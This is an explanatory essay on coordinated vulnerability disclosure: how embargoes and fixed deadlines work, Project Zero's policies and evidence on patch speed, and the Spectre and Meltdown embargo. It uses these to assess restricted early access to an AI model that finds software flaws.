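# Vulnerability disclosure embargoes as a model for releasing AI capabilities

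## What is a disclosure embargo, and how could an AI release follow one?

A disclosure embargo is an agreement between people who know of a security flaw in software or hardware to keep it secret until a set date. The delay gives those who can fix the flaw time to do so before attackers learn of it. Embargoes are part of a wider practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and the parties agree when to publish. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits such flaws, and let selected defenders use it first. This looks much like an embargo, though how far the likeness goes depends on how embargoes work.

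### The life of one flaw

Consider a hypothetical but typical case in which a volunteer looks after a small free library for opening image files. A library is code that other programs include so that their authors don't have to write it themselves, and the person or team responsible for it is its maintainer. A web browser company uses this library, and so does a supplier of software that hospitals use to view X-rays.

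On 2 March a researcher notices that the library never checks the picture size written at the start of each file. A file with a false size makes the library write data past the end of the memory it has set aside, and an attacker can craft such a file to run commands on the machine that opens it. This is a vulnerability, or flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports between finders and software makers. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability broadly as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. In this case, the unwritten policy is that opening a picture should not give someone else control of the computer.

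To confirm her finding, the researcher builds a picture file that starts the calculator program on any machine that opens it. The file is an exploit, which CERT/CC defines as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Hers is a harmless proof of concept, but a criminal's exploit for the same flaw might lock the hospital's disks.

On 4 March she writes privately to the maintainer. He has to reproduce the problem, decide how urgent it is beside his other work, and write a fix, or patch. Official advice is that he should at least answer quickly. The American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies behind CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggest that suppliers reply within a set time, such as two or three business days, though they grant that expectations differ for open-source maintainers. (CISA is the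 US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

The browser company and the hospital supplier each ship their own copy of the library. If the browser company publishes its update in March, anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out what the change was for, and attack the hospitals. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), a post on the security blog Rants of a deranged squirrel, explains that this danger is why a flaw with more than one affected vendor calls for a shared date. (A vendor is whoever makes or maintains an affected product, paid or not.) So the researcher, the maintainer and the two companies agree to an embargo, under which nobody will publish anything before ten in the morning on 2 June, ninety days after the report.

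CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement among peers, unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract with penalties. Any participant may refuse the terms or leave at any time. The others may exclude anyone who refuses the terms from the whole case. They should stop sharing information about the case with anyone who leaves early, and may be less willing to cooperate with that participant in later cases. CERT/CC wants every embargo to have an exact end date, last between a few days and a few months, and include as few participants as the repair allows, because an embargo is more likely to fail the longer it lasts and the more people it includes. It also rules out extending an embargo repeatedly to avoid ever publishing. Participants may publish once the embargo ends, but they are not required to.

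An embargo differs from a disclosure deadline, although the two often end on the same day. The researcher sets a deadline herself when she reports the flaw, and publishes on that date whether or not a fix exists, whereas an embargo needs the other parties' consent. If she cannot work out which companies use the library, or cannot get an answer from them, she can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to find them and pass on her report.

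Before 2 June the flaw also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that identifies each flaw by a year and a serial number. The browser company, the hospital and the makers of security tools can then tell that they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. On the agreed morning, the maintainer and both companies release their patches, each with an advisory that tells users what to install. The researcher publishes her own account, and the CVE record follows.

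The flaw is still dangerous after 2 June. If a criminal had learned of it in April, it would have been a zero-day, meaning a flaw that has no fix when attackers or the public learn of it. CERT/CC avoids the term because people disagree about what it covers. From 2 June the flaw is an n-day, meaning one that is already fixed or public but still open on systems that nobody has updated. The n is the number of days that have passed. The browser updates itself overnight, but the hospital has to test the new viewer and find an hour when it can take the workstations down, so it doesn't finish until September. The time between a fix becoming available and reaching users' devices is called the patch gap, and for the hospital it is about three months.

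CERT/CC distinguishes between a product, such as the X-ray viewer, and an instance of it, such as the copy running in one radiology department. Coordinated disclosure repairs the product, but whoever runs each instance has to repair it. For some devices that means new firmware or even new hardware, which can take a very long time or never happen. An embargo therefore covers only the repair of the product and ends when fixes exist. The hospital is probably in more danger in mid-June, when the flaw is public and its machines are still vulnerable, than it was in mid-May.

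It was not safe in May either, since nothing in the agreement prevents a stranger from finding the same defect. Independently finding a flaw that someone else is keeping secret is called rediscovery. The July 2026 guide gives it as a reason why long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. Each week of secrecy allows more time for the repair, but also more time for a second, perhaps hostile, finder to discover the flaw.

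### What the finder can choose

The researcher did not have to write to the maintainer at all, because whoever finds a flaw decides how to disclose it. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires US civilian agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, reminds those agencies that anyone who knows about a flaw can publish it at any time without warning them.

She could publish everything on 2 March, including the exploit, which is called full disclosure. Its defenders argue that people who run the software deserve to know what attackers may already know. With the details, they can protect themselves, for instance by switching off image previews, and press the vendor for a fix. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* adds that other researchers can reproduce and confirm the finding. But on 2 March there is no patch, and every criminal who reads the post has a working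 exploit.

The finder of a flaw could also tell only the vendor, which then decides whether anyone else ever hears of it. Most bug bounty programmes, which pay finders for reports, still require this, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a post on the blog of disclose.io, which offers a tool for writing disclosure policies. The hope is that attackers are less likely to find a flaw that few people know about. Vendors also like to avoid bad press. But a vendor that can keep a flaw quiet for ever has little reason to hurry, and one that decides against a fix leaves its users exposed without their knowing it. It is hard to establish whether this secrecy works because, as CERT/CC points out, the cases stay out of public view.

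The third policy is to tell the vendor privately and set a date for publishing the flaw. The private report gives the vendor a head start on attackers, and the deadline gives it a reason to act promptly. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, made ninety days the best-known deadline. The researcher can also limit what she publishes. She might describe the flaw on 2 June but hold back her exploit, so that users know to update while attackers still have to develop an exploit themselves.

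A dated report depends on the threat of full disclosure, so it is not simply a milder alternative. If the vendor lets the date pass, the finder publishes anyway. A vendor that did not believe she would do so could treat the date as optional.

### How the custom grew out of a quarrel

CERT/CC began coordinating vulnerability reports in 1988. Some people who found flaws came to think that the official channels, particularly CERT/CC, were failing. In November 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded. Elias Levy, who moderated the list from 1996 to 2001, later recalled that vendors were not making patches at all in its early days, so members concentrated on how to fix the software themselves. Bugtraq grew from about 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 to more than 40,000 by February 2000. Much of the pressure for full disclosure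 came from this experience of ignored reports, and principles about openness played a smaller part than later arguments might suggest.

Opponents of full disclosure made their case most sharply in 2001, after a run of computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre, and Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, argued that the security community had helped the worms' writers by publishing what amounted to blueprints. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied the next month in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2001), accusing Microsoft of leading a drive to restrict the free flow of information about flaws. The argument led to a set of procedures that gave each side part of what it wanted. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed one in 2002 under the name "responsible" disclosure. CERT/CC and many others have since replaced "responsible"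 with "coordinated", because finders and vendors each used the word to call the other side irresponsible. The procedures became an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. ISO (2014) issued guidelines for vendors on handling reports, and ISO (2018) replaced them with a second edition, which it confirmed in 2024 and now lists for revision. The dispute never quite ended. When Bugtraq reopened under a new owner in August 2026, Jeff Moss, the founder of the DEF CON hacker conference, wrote to the list and again raised the question of full versus coordinated disclosure.

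### From a flaw to a model

Suppose an AI company trains a model that can repeatedly find flaws in other people's code, as the researcher did on 2 March. If the company sells access to everyone at once, the maintainer and the criminal start looking for flaws at the same time. The criminal needs only one flaw he can use, while the maintainer has to find that same flaw, write a patch, and wait for the hospital to install it.

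The company can instead keep the model from the public for a time and give early access to the maintainer, the browser company and the hospital supplier, who run it on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. When the company later opens the model to everyone, a criminal who uses it to search the image library finds no flaws, or at least far fewer than he would have found before. This follows the reasoning of an embargo, with the model in place of the secret, the chosen defenders in place of the vendors told early, and general release in place of publication. The restricted-access period is the time when only those defenders may use the model. It ends with the capability release, when a model with a new level of ability, here finding and exploiting flaws, becomes available to the general public.

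Such an arrangement also includes ordinary embargoes, because each flaw the model finds still needs its own private report, patch and date, as the flaw in the image library did. The analogy is about the additional embargo on the model itself. Flaws in AI systems are a separate subject, for which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting system; here, the AI finds the flaws.

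The comparison is also made outside academia. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, described the restricted release of Mythos to roughly 50 organisations as in many respects "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged". The essay also objected that a private company alone was deciding which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. Someone who finds a software flaw has similar power under the older custom, but only over that flaw and a handful of vendors.

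The embargo rules that finders and vendors worked out for single flaws can guide the release of an AI model only if three conditions hold. Withholding the model for a while must do some good, as keeping a flaw secret does. The defenders who get early access must be the ones who can make the repairs, as vendors can. And by the time of general release, users such as hospitals must have a fix to install, as they should when a flaw is published.

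## How do fixed disclosure deadlines work, and do they speed up fixes?

Suppose 2 June comes and the maintainer of the image library still has no patch. He asks the researcher for three more weeks. If she publishes anyway, criminals can start attacking the hospital that afternoon. If she waits, nobody is visibly worse off, and the patch will probably arrive. Waiting looks kinder, and it will look kinder again if he asks for another extension. A vendor that expects her to reason like this can safely delay the repair to do work that earns money.

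A disclosure deadline gets her out of this position, provided that she stops deciding case by case. She sets the date before anyone knows whether the vendor will miss it, and she gives every vendor the same number of days. Publishing an unfixed flaw harms the users of one product now and mostly benefits users of other products later, whose vendors have seen that she keeps to her deadlines. This makes a deadline hard to defend in any single case, even if it is right as a policy.

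Vendors also have an economic reason to be slow. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a social planner who decides how long the flaw stays secret. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of what attacks cost its customers, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The planner can make the vendor release it sooner by shortening the secret period.

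Google's Project Zero has tried to convince vendors that it will enforce its ninety-day deadline. Willis (2020), writing for the team, described its principles as simple, consistent and fair, with the same rules for every vendor. Because Google competes with many of the companies whose flaws it publishes, Google (2015) promised that its own Chrome and Android would face the same deadline. By July 2025 the team had extended a deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, according to its updated FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), which is too rarely for a vendor to plan on getting an extension. Four of the ten were flaws that attackers were already using, which carry a much shorter limit, and four were in Samsung's Exynos modems.

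### From 45 days to 90

Luening (2000) reported for CNET that CERT/CC began publishing flaws that vendors had not fixed under a new policy in October 2000. Hernan (2000) announced on the Bugtraq mailing list that, from 9 October, CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed.

The 45-day deadline was, and still is, a flexible default. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication when attackers are using a flaw, and later publication when the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC also negotiates other dates with vendors when necessary. It says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, and that a shorter period would not realistically help. It also argues against keeping unfixed flaws secret, because finders who see no responsible route to publication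 often feel forced to publish on their own.

Others chose longer periods. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme then owned by HP, cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 in March 2014, according to eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions*. Project Zero started that July with ninety days, which Google later called a middle-of-the-road choice. By then, Google's researchers had let vendors set the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some bugs were never fixed. Project Zero's reports carried a notice, quoted by The Register (2015), that they would "automatically become visible to the public" after ninety days without a patch.

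### Two days before the patch

The automatic rule soon affected Microsoft. Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 on 30 September 2014, according to a Google statement in Engadget's *Google posts Windows 8.1 vulnerability before Microsoft can patch it* (2015). Microsoft did not patch it in time, and on 30 December the details went public with a working demonstration program. In January, Google published another Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to fix it. Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month, and it had asked Google to wait until the next one, 13 January.

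In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, who ran the company's security response centre, wrote that Google's decision to publish felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might suffer for it. He also objected to fixed dates in general. He argued that fixes differ greatly in difficulty, since changing an online service is very different from changing an old platform on which thousands of companies have built. He added that most customers can do nothing about a published flaw until the vendor releases an update. eWeek's *Google Project Zero Continues Its Microsoft Zero-Day Assault* (2015) reported that Google still published two more Windows flaws when they reached their ninetieth day on 15 January.

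Betz also said that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix is out, and that they exploit flaws published without a fix far more often. He gave no figures, and even figures that supported him could undercount attacks on secret flaws, which are harder to notice because defenders don't know to look for them. Project Zero says it regularly finds attackers already using flaws that it has just discovered independently.

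Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little short-term difference to attackers. It says a real attack needs several flaws, a typical report covers only one, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have managed without the report. The December flaw partly fits this argument. It let a program already running on a machine gain higher privileges, so an attacker first needed another way in. But the argument depends on few unfixed flaws being published, and it comes from the team that publishes them.

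In February 2015 Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that are about to miss the deadline and say beforehand which day their patch will come out. Deadlines that fall on a weekend or a US public holiday also move to the next working day. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, thought these were reasonable concessions that kept the main message of patching quickly. They would have covered the two days by which Microsoft missed its deadline. Some commentators had doubted the value of a fully automatic rule, though one of them, Wisniewski, told TechCentral.ie that it at least protected Google from accusations of vindictiveness. The grace period keeps most of that protection because any vendor can get it on the same terms.

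### How the days count now

Until 2020, Project Zero published a flaw's details after ninety days or once the vendor had fixed it, whichever came first. A vendor that worked fast might see the details come out while few of its customers had updated. For 2020, the team tried waiting until day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw sooner. Customers then had seventy days before publication to install a patch released on day 20, but none if the patch came out on day 90. Willis expected vendors to work faster to give their customers that extra time.

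It didn't work very well. Willis (2021) reported that the team had seen no significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches, and vendors still worried that the details would appear before most users had updated. So in 2021 the team adopted a rule it calls "90+30", which gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch and then gives users 30 days to install it before the details come out. In Google Project Zero's examples, a bug patched on day 47 is disclosed on day 77, and one patched on day 83 is disclosed on day 113.

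If there is no patch and no grace period, the details are published on day 90, and users have no time to install a patch before then. With a grace period, the details are published on day 120 regardless of when the patch arrives, so each extra day the vendor takes leaves users one less day to install it. A patch on day 100, for example, gives them twenty days instead of thirty.

When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of ninety, because secrecy then mainly withholds information from defenders. If there is no patch by day 7, the details are published that day. If the vendor releases a patch on day 5, the details are published 30 days later, on day 35. The vendor can also ask for three extra days, in which case the details are published on day 37.

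Willis admitted that "90+30" was a slight step backwards for defenders, who use the technical details to test patches and detect attacks. He planned to make up for this by shortening both periods, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they were still 90 and 30 days in July 2025.

In July 2025, Project Zero changed the beginning of the process. It started a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis said the team was worried about an "upstream patch gap", the delay between one company having a fix and the companies that build on its product shipping that fix to users. In the image library example, the hospital supplier would learn in the second week of March that the library had an unpublished flaw, though not what the flaw was, and could set aside time for an update in the spring.

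Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, since they contain no technical details, but accepted that they would bring unwelcome attention to vendors with nobody downstream. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

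### Do vendors patch faster?

The main independent study is older than Project Zero. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records of flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which then hosted Bugtraq, to estimate how publishing a flaw changes the time a vendor takes to patch it. They found that publication raises the instantaneous probability of a patch nearly two and a half times. Roughly, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing its patch on a given day while the flaw is secret, that chance rises to about 2.5% once the flaw is public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

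This is good evidence that vendors dislike having an unfixed flaw in public view, which gives deadlines their force. It is weaker evidence about the effect of deadlines themselves. A deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication, and most vendors given one patch in time, so they never have the unfixed flaw published. The flaws published early also weren't chosen at random. They may have been easier to find or already in use by attackers, and vendors might have hurried to fix them anyway. Adjusting for severity removes only part of this bias.

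Project Zero's figures come from an actual deadline, but the team is reporting on its own programme. In early 2015, Google counted 154 fixed flaws, 85% of which vendors had fixed within ninety days. The share was 95% among flaws both reported and fixed since 1 October 2014. The second figure makes the policy look better than it was, because a flaw reported in December that took more than ninety days to fix would not yet have been counted in February.

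Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within ninety days, according to Google Project Zero's figures for July 2025. That is about the same share as in early 2015. Vendors fixed another 238 during the two-week grace period, which brings the share counted as fixed in time to 96.9%. The headline figure has therefore risen because it now includes fixes made up to day 104. Some vendors may have taken the extra days only because they were available.

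The average time to a fix is more informative than the share of deadlines met. The following table gives averages in days from Schoen (2022) for flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021 and that vendors had since fixed, with the number of flaws in brackets.

| Vendor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 63 (13) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 87 (18) | 76 (16) |
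| Google | 49 (26) | 22 (13) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 22 (8) | 15 (5) |
| Others | 63 (54) | 54 (35) | 29 (14) |
| All | 67 (199) | 54 (87) | 52 (63) |

The overall average fell by fifteen days, but much of that drop came from the mixed group of "others", which Schoen warns may have changed because the team looked at different products. Without that group, the average fell from about 68 days to 59. The numbers for each vendor are also small. The largest drop came between 2019 and 2020, when Willis had seen no significant shift, so it would be unwise to rely much on either reading.

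A bigger difficulty is that every vendor in the table faced the ninety-day deadline in all three years, so there is no group without a deadline to compare them with. Monthly or automatic updates were also becoming normal for other reasons, which could have sped up fixes. Google Project Zero reports longer-term changes at two vendors. One responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and the other doubled how often it released security updates. Keeping to one product removes some of the doubt about changing targets, but Project Zero names neither vendor, and these may be its best cases.

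Schoen suspects that vendors act faster on Project Zero's reports than on other finders' because they trust the reports and know that the team will publish. A credible deadline should work this way, but it also means that a less famous researcher cannot expect the same 52 days. The team understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports that have no deadline, so its statistics may improve partly because other flaws wait longer.

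On balance, the evidence favours deadlines, mainly because vendors were so slow when they set the disclosure date themselves. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement since then is due to deadlines.

Browser makers that publish their source code leave a record of when a fix enters the code and when users receive it. In Schoen's data on 75 flaws in Chrome, Firefox and WebKit (the engine inside Apple's Safari), the fix took 8.8 days on average to enter the code and another 37.3 days to reach a release. WebKit took 61 days to release a fix after it entered the code, and during that time attackers could read the fix and work out the flaw. At least for browsers, a deadline can therefore save the most time by speeding up the release schedule. Schoen likewise blames Microsoft's slow average on its monthly patch day.

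### Patches that arrive on time and don't work

A vendor under pressure can also meet the deadline by releasing a bad patch. Willis complained that vendors were too often "papering over the cracks" of a reported flaw and leaving its cause in place, so attackers could revive an old exploit with small changes. He conceded that the team's own push for speed might be making this worse. The team gave every vendor the full ninety days before publication partly so that vendors would have time to find the cause and look for similar flaws.

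Project Zero also stopped setting a new deadline when a patch turns out to be incomplete. Instead, the team adds the new details to the existing report, which may already be public. A vendor that rushes out a patch therefore risks immediate disclosure of a flaw it hasn't fully fixed.

The figures on days to fix don't show how often rushed patches fail, because they record when a patch came out but not whether it worked. A rushed patch improves the average even if it fails. However, in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, a longer secret period does not always lead to a better patch, because the vendor may just start later.

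### OpenAI leaves the date open

In June 2025 OpenAI published rules for reporting flaws that its AI systems find in other people's software, but set no disclosure deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company's models will probably find more flaws, and more complex ones, which may need closer work with maintainers and more time to fix properly. OpenAI wanted a developer-friendly policy while the norms were still developing.

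The September version of OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the vendor's consent before OpenAI publishes a flaw. OpenAI may still publish without it, for instance when attackers are using the flaw, the vendor can't be reached, or the vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence" after the report. A slow vendor therefore risks publication without its consent, but OpenAI has to judge in each case whether the vendor has been slow enough. A fixed deadline removes the need for that judgment. A maintainer who gets a report from OpenAI cannot tell from the policy whether he has a month or a year to fix the flaw.

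In *disclosure timing*, CERT/CC accepts that some finders are more flexible than others but advises them to declare their policy in advance so that nobody is surprised. OpenAI has declared that its timing is flexible, so maintainers at least know to ask about it. Flexibility may suit a volunteer who gets twenty valid reports in a week and couldn't fix them all within ninety days, even under threat of publication. But a large company that has the engineers and would rather use them elsewhere has much less reason to hurry without a fixed deadline.

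That summer, by contrast, Google kept the ninety-day deadline for Big Sleep, a project in which Google DeepMind and Project Zero use AI to look for flaws. Big Sleep also joined the trial of early notices.

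## What did the embargo for Spectre and Meltdown achieve, and where did it fail?

Project Zero's ninety-day deadline works best when the vendor that receives the report can repair the flaw alone. In June 2017 the team reported flaws that no vendor could repair alone, because they lay in the processors of most modern computers and phones. Fixes had to come from chipmakers and from the companies that provide operating systems, browsers and cloud services, and many of these companies compete with each other. They kept the flaws, which researchers named Meltdown and Spectre, secret for seven months. Congress then asked them for an explanation, and their letters and testimony describe in some detail how the embargo worked.

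### How many people to tell

A shared embargo makes fast vendors wait for slow ones. Without it, an early patch for Windows could have shown attackers how to break into Linux machines. Art Manion of CERT/CC told the Senate that disclosure between one finder and one vendor is largely a solved problem, but disclosure among many vendors is not. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), he attributed much of the difficulty to deciding whom to tell and when. Each vendor included can have a fix ready for its users when the flaw is made public, but each one also adds to the risk of a leak.

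A simple model shows how fast the risk grows. Suppose that *n* parties know the secret for *T* days, and that each has the same small chance *e* of leaking it on any given day, whatever the others do. One party keeps quiet for one day with probability 1 − *e*. For the secret to hold, every party has to keep quiet on every day, which gives (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* × *T* times. When *e* is small, this is very nearly

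exp(−*n* · *e* · *T*)

If *e* is 1 in 10,000, a figure made up for illustration, and *T* is 180 days, then with 10 parties the exponent is −0.18 and the embargo has about an 84% chance of holding. With 50 parties the exponent is −0.9 and the chance falls to 41%. An embargo with 50 parties would have to end after 36 days to be as likely to hold as the 180-day embargo with 10. Manion likewise advised shorter embargoes for broader cases.

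The other way to limit the risk is to tell some parties later. Suppose ten vendors know for the full 180 days and forty more hear only in the last two weeks. The chance of keeping the secret to the end is then about 79%, compared with 41% if all fifty know from the start. But if the secret leaks before those last two weeks, the forty get no advance notice.

In practice, some parties are more likely to leak than others. A vendor that changes its software in public can reveal the secret through the change itself, even if nobody talks.

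### What the two flaws allowed

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explained that some side effects can remain. A malicious program can use these to work out the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read, including passwords and encryption keys.

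Meltdown broke the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles everyone's data. Fortune (2018) described it as specific to Intel chips. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. It was harder to exploit than Meltdown, but also harder to fix.

In both cases an attacker first had to run code on the target machine. This requirement gives an office computer some protection, though Manion warned that a malicious website could also carry out such attacks through the browser. It protects a cloud provider much less, because the provider rents out parts of the same machine to strangers. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, and Google's tests showed that one virtual machine could read the memory of another.

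### From June to January

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Arm designs processors that other companies manufacture. According to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018), Arm's account to the Senate, within ten days the company told partners who build their own designs on its architecture about the flaws, because Arm could not check those designs. Partners who use Arm's finished designs did not hear until January 2018. They would also be affected, but had no fix of their own to develop.

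The chipmakers also assumed that Horn had told the rest of Google. He had not, and Google's incident response team learned of the flaws 45 days after the report, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), which covered a conference panel with Google, Microsoft and Red Hat.

Ninety days would have ended on 30 August. Intel (2018), in a letter to a House committee, wrote that Project Zero extended the period to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies that were working on fixes. Intel then bound its own customers to secrecy until the same date. Microsoft and Apple heard in August, and Linux vendors such as Red Hat and SUSE in September, according to a timeline by the Linux developer Thomas Gleixner. (Gleixner (2019), in *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, tells the story from the Linux side. Red Hat's own representative put its official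 notice at the end of November.)

The work on fixes left out web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working browser attack. In early November the chipmakers, the researchers and a few other vendors met in person for the first time. Eric Doerr of Microsoft said collaboration really began then, five months after the flaws were reported.

By then part of the repair was public. Linux developers normally discuss and merge code in the open, and in October they had posted patches that separate the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs, which stops Meltdown. As a cover story, they said the patches were meant to protect an older defence that hides where the kernel sits in memory. But the patches slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, usually blocks patches that do that. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in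 our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports on a panel of developers who recalled that people became suspicious because he accepted them. In November, someone also noticed a similar change in a test version of Windows.

On 2 January, The Register worked out from these changes that Intel's processors had a serious design flaw (*'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign*, 2018). By the next day, according to an update to the story, a PhD student in Amsterdam had written a program that used the flaw to read kernel memory. Google published that day, six days earlier than planned, citing the press reports and growing speculation.

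Intel called this a leak, but none of these accounts names a participant who broke the agreement. Doerr was astonished that the secret had lasted so long with thousands of people working on it. The repair gave the secret away because Linux had to be patched in public, so leaving out a few more vendors would probably not have kept it hidden.

### Who heard late, or not at all

The time each party had to prepare before 3 January varied enormously.

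| Party | When it learned | Notice before publication | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD, Arm | 1 June | 216 days | TechTarget |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | About 170 days | TechTarget |
| Microsoft, Apple | August | Four to five months | Gleixner |
| Linux maintainers for Intel and AMD chips: Meltdown, in part | October | Two to three months | Gleixner |
| The same maintainers: Spectre | 21 December | 13 days | Gleixner |
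| FreeBSD, another open-source operating system | Around Christmas | About 11 days | Edge |
| US-CERT and CERT/CC | 3 January | None | Intel |

Intel also restricted how Linux developers could work together, according to a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel (eWeek, 2018). Normally the kernel's security team brings in the right experts and the companies that distribute Linux work on one fix. This time Intel dealt separately with SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical and wouldn't let them talk to each other, so each came up with a different solution. Intel never told Oracle. It also excluded Debian, a version of Linux run by volunteers, although Kroah-Hartman estimated that most of the world runs either Debian or a kernel of its own. The developers complained until Intel let them talk in the last week of December.

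Keeping teams such as SUSE's and Red Hat's from talking to each other is the hardest part of the embargo to defend. Both companies already knew about the vulnerabilities, so letting them share their work would not have added anyone to the embargo. The separation may have limited how much any one company could leak, but it meant that several teams did the same difficult work separately and badly.

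Smaller cloud companies had no notice. Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced soon after the news broke that their cloud customers were largely protected, whereas DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. The technology chief of Joyent, another cloud provider, complained that others had a six-month head start. Katie McLaughlin's employer, Divio, coped by switching its customers' websites to read-only. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that giving early notice only to the largest providers puts their smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

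Intel's choice of which customers to warn early also caused a political row. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Fox Business, said that the computer maker Lenovo had early notice but the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA) did not. The cloud provider Alibaba was also told early, according to a person familiar with the company. Senator John Thune later said his committee had confirmed that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei knew in advance too, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

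Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it nearly certain that the Chinese government knew too, because it routinely monitors such communications. He was inferring this, and researchers had no evidence that anyone had misused the information. Alibaba called the suggestion that it might have told the authorities baseless, and Lenovo said that a non-disclosure agreement covered what it knew. Both companies also had customers to protect, and leaving the companies out because they were Chinese would have exposed those customers on the day of publication. It is harder to see why the US government could not have had the same warning.

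### The companies' defence

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies in January 2018 and questioned whether embargoes on security flaws in general still made sense. But the lawmakers acknowledged the danger of publishing too soon, according to The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reported that the companies said they had followed standard industry practice. None had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before the flaws became public. Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it had left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to tell the government.

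Intel gave the fullest defence. It said it had told only companies that could help develop, test or install the fixes, and that there was no sign attackers were using the flaws. It argued that the risk to the computers that control power stations and factories was probably low, because they rarely run outside software. It also argued that telling their operators would not have produced the fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Intel added that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws were published early, before it could do so.

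The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none occurred, since Kim told the Senate that Arm had no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the flaws. A power company cannot write a fix for a processor, as Intel argued, but it does have to test and install one. Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote that late notice to companies with long testing procedures can significantly increase the risk, in a letter to CERT/CC quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

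Surprise also led to bad advice. US-CERT first referred the public to an advisory that said only replacing the processor would fully remove the flaws. US-CERT later told people to install patches instead. It might have avoided the mistake if it had received the technical details a few weeks earlier.

Intel also could not rely on briefing governments at the last minute, because an early leak would cancel the briefing just when governments most needed it. Manion gave the similar example of a Microsoft programme that warns governments five days before the company publishes a flaw. Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early, before that warning was due. When the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) asked companies whom they had told, only IBM reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk (2018).

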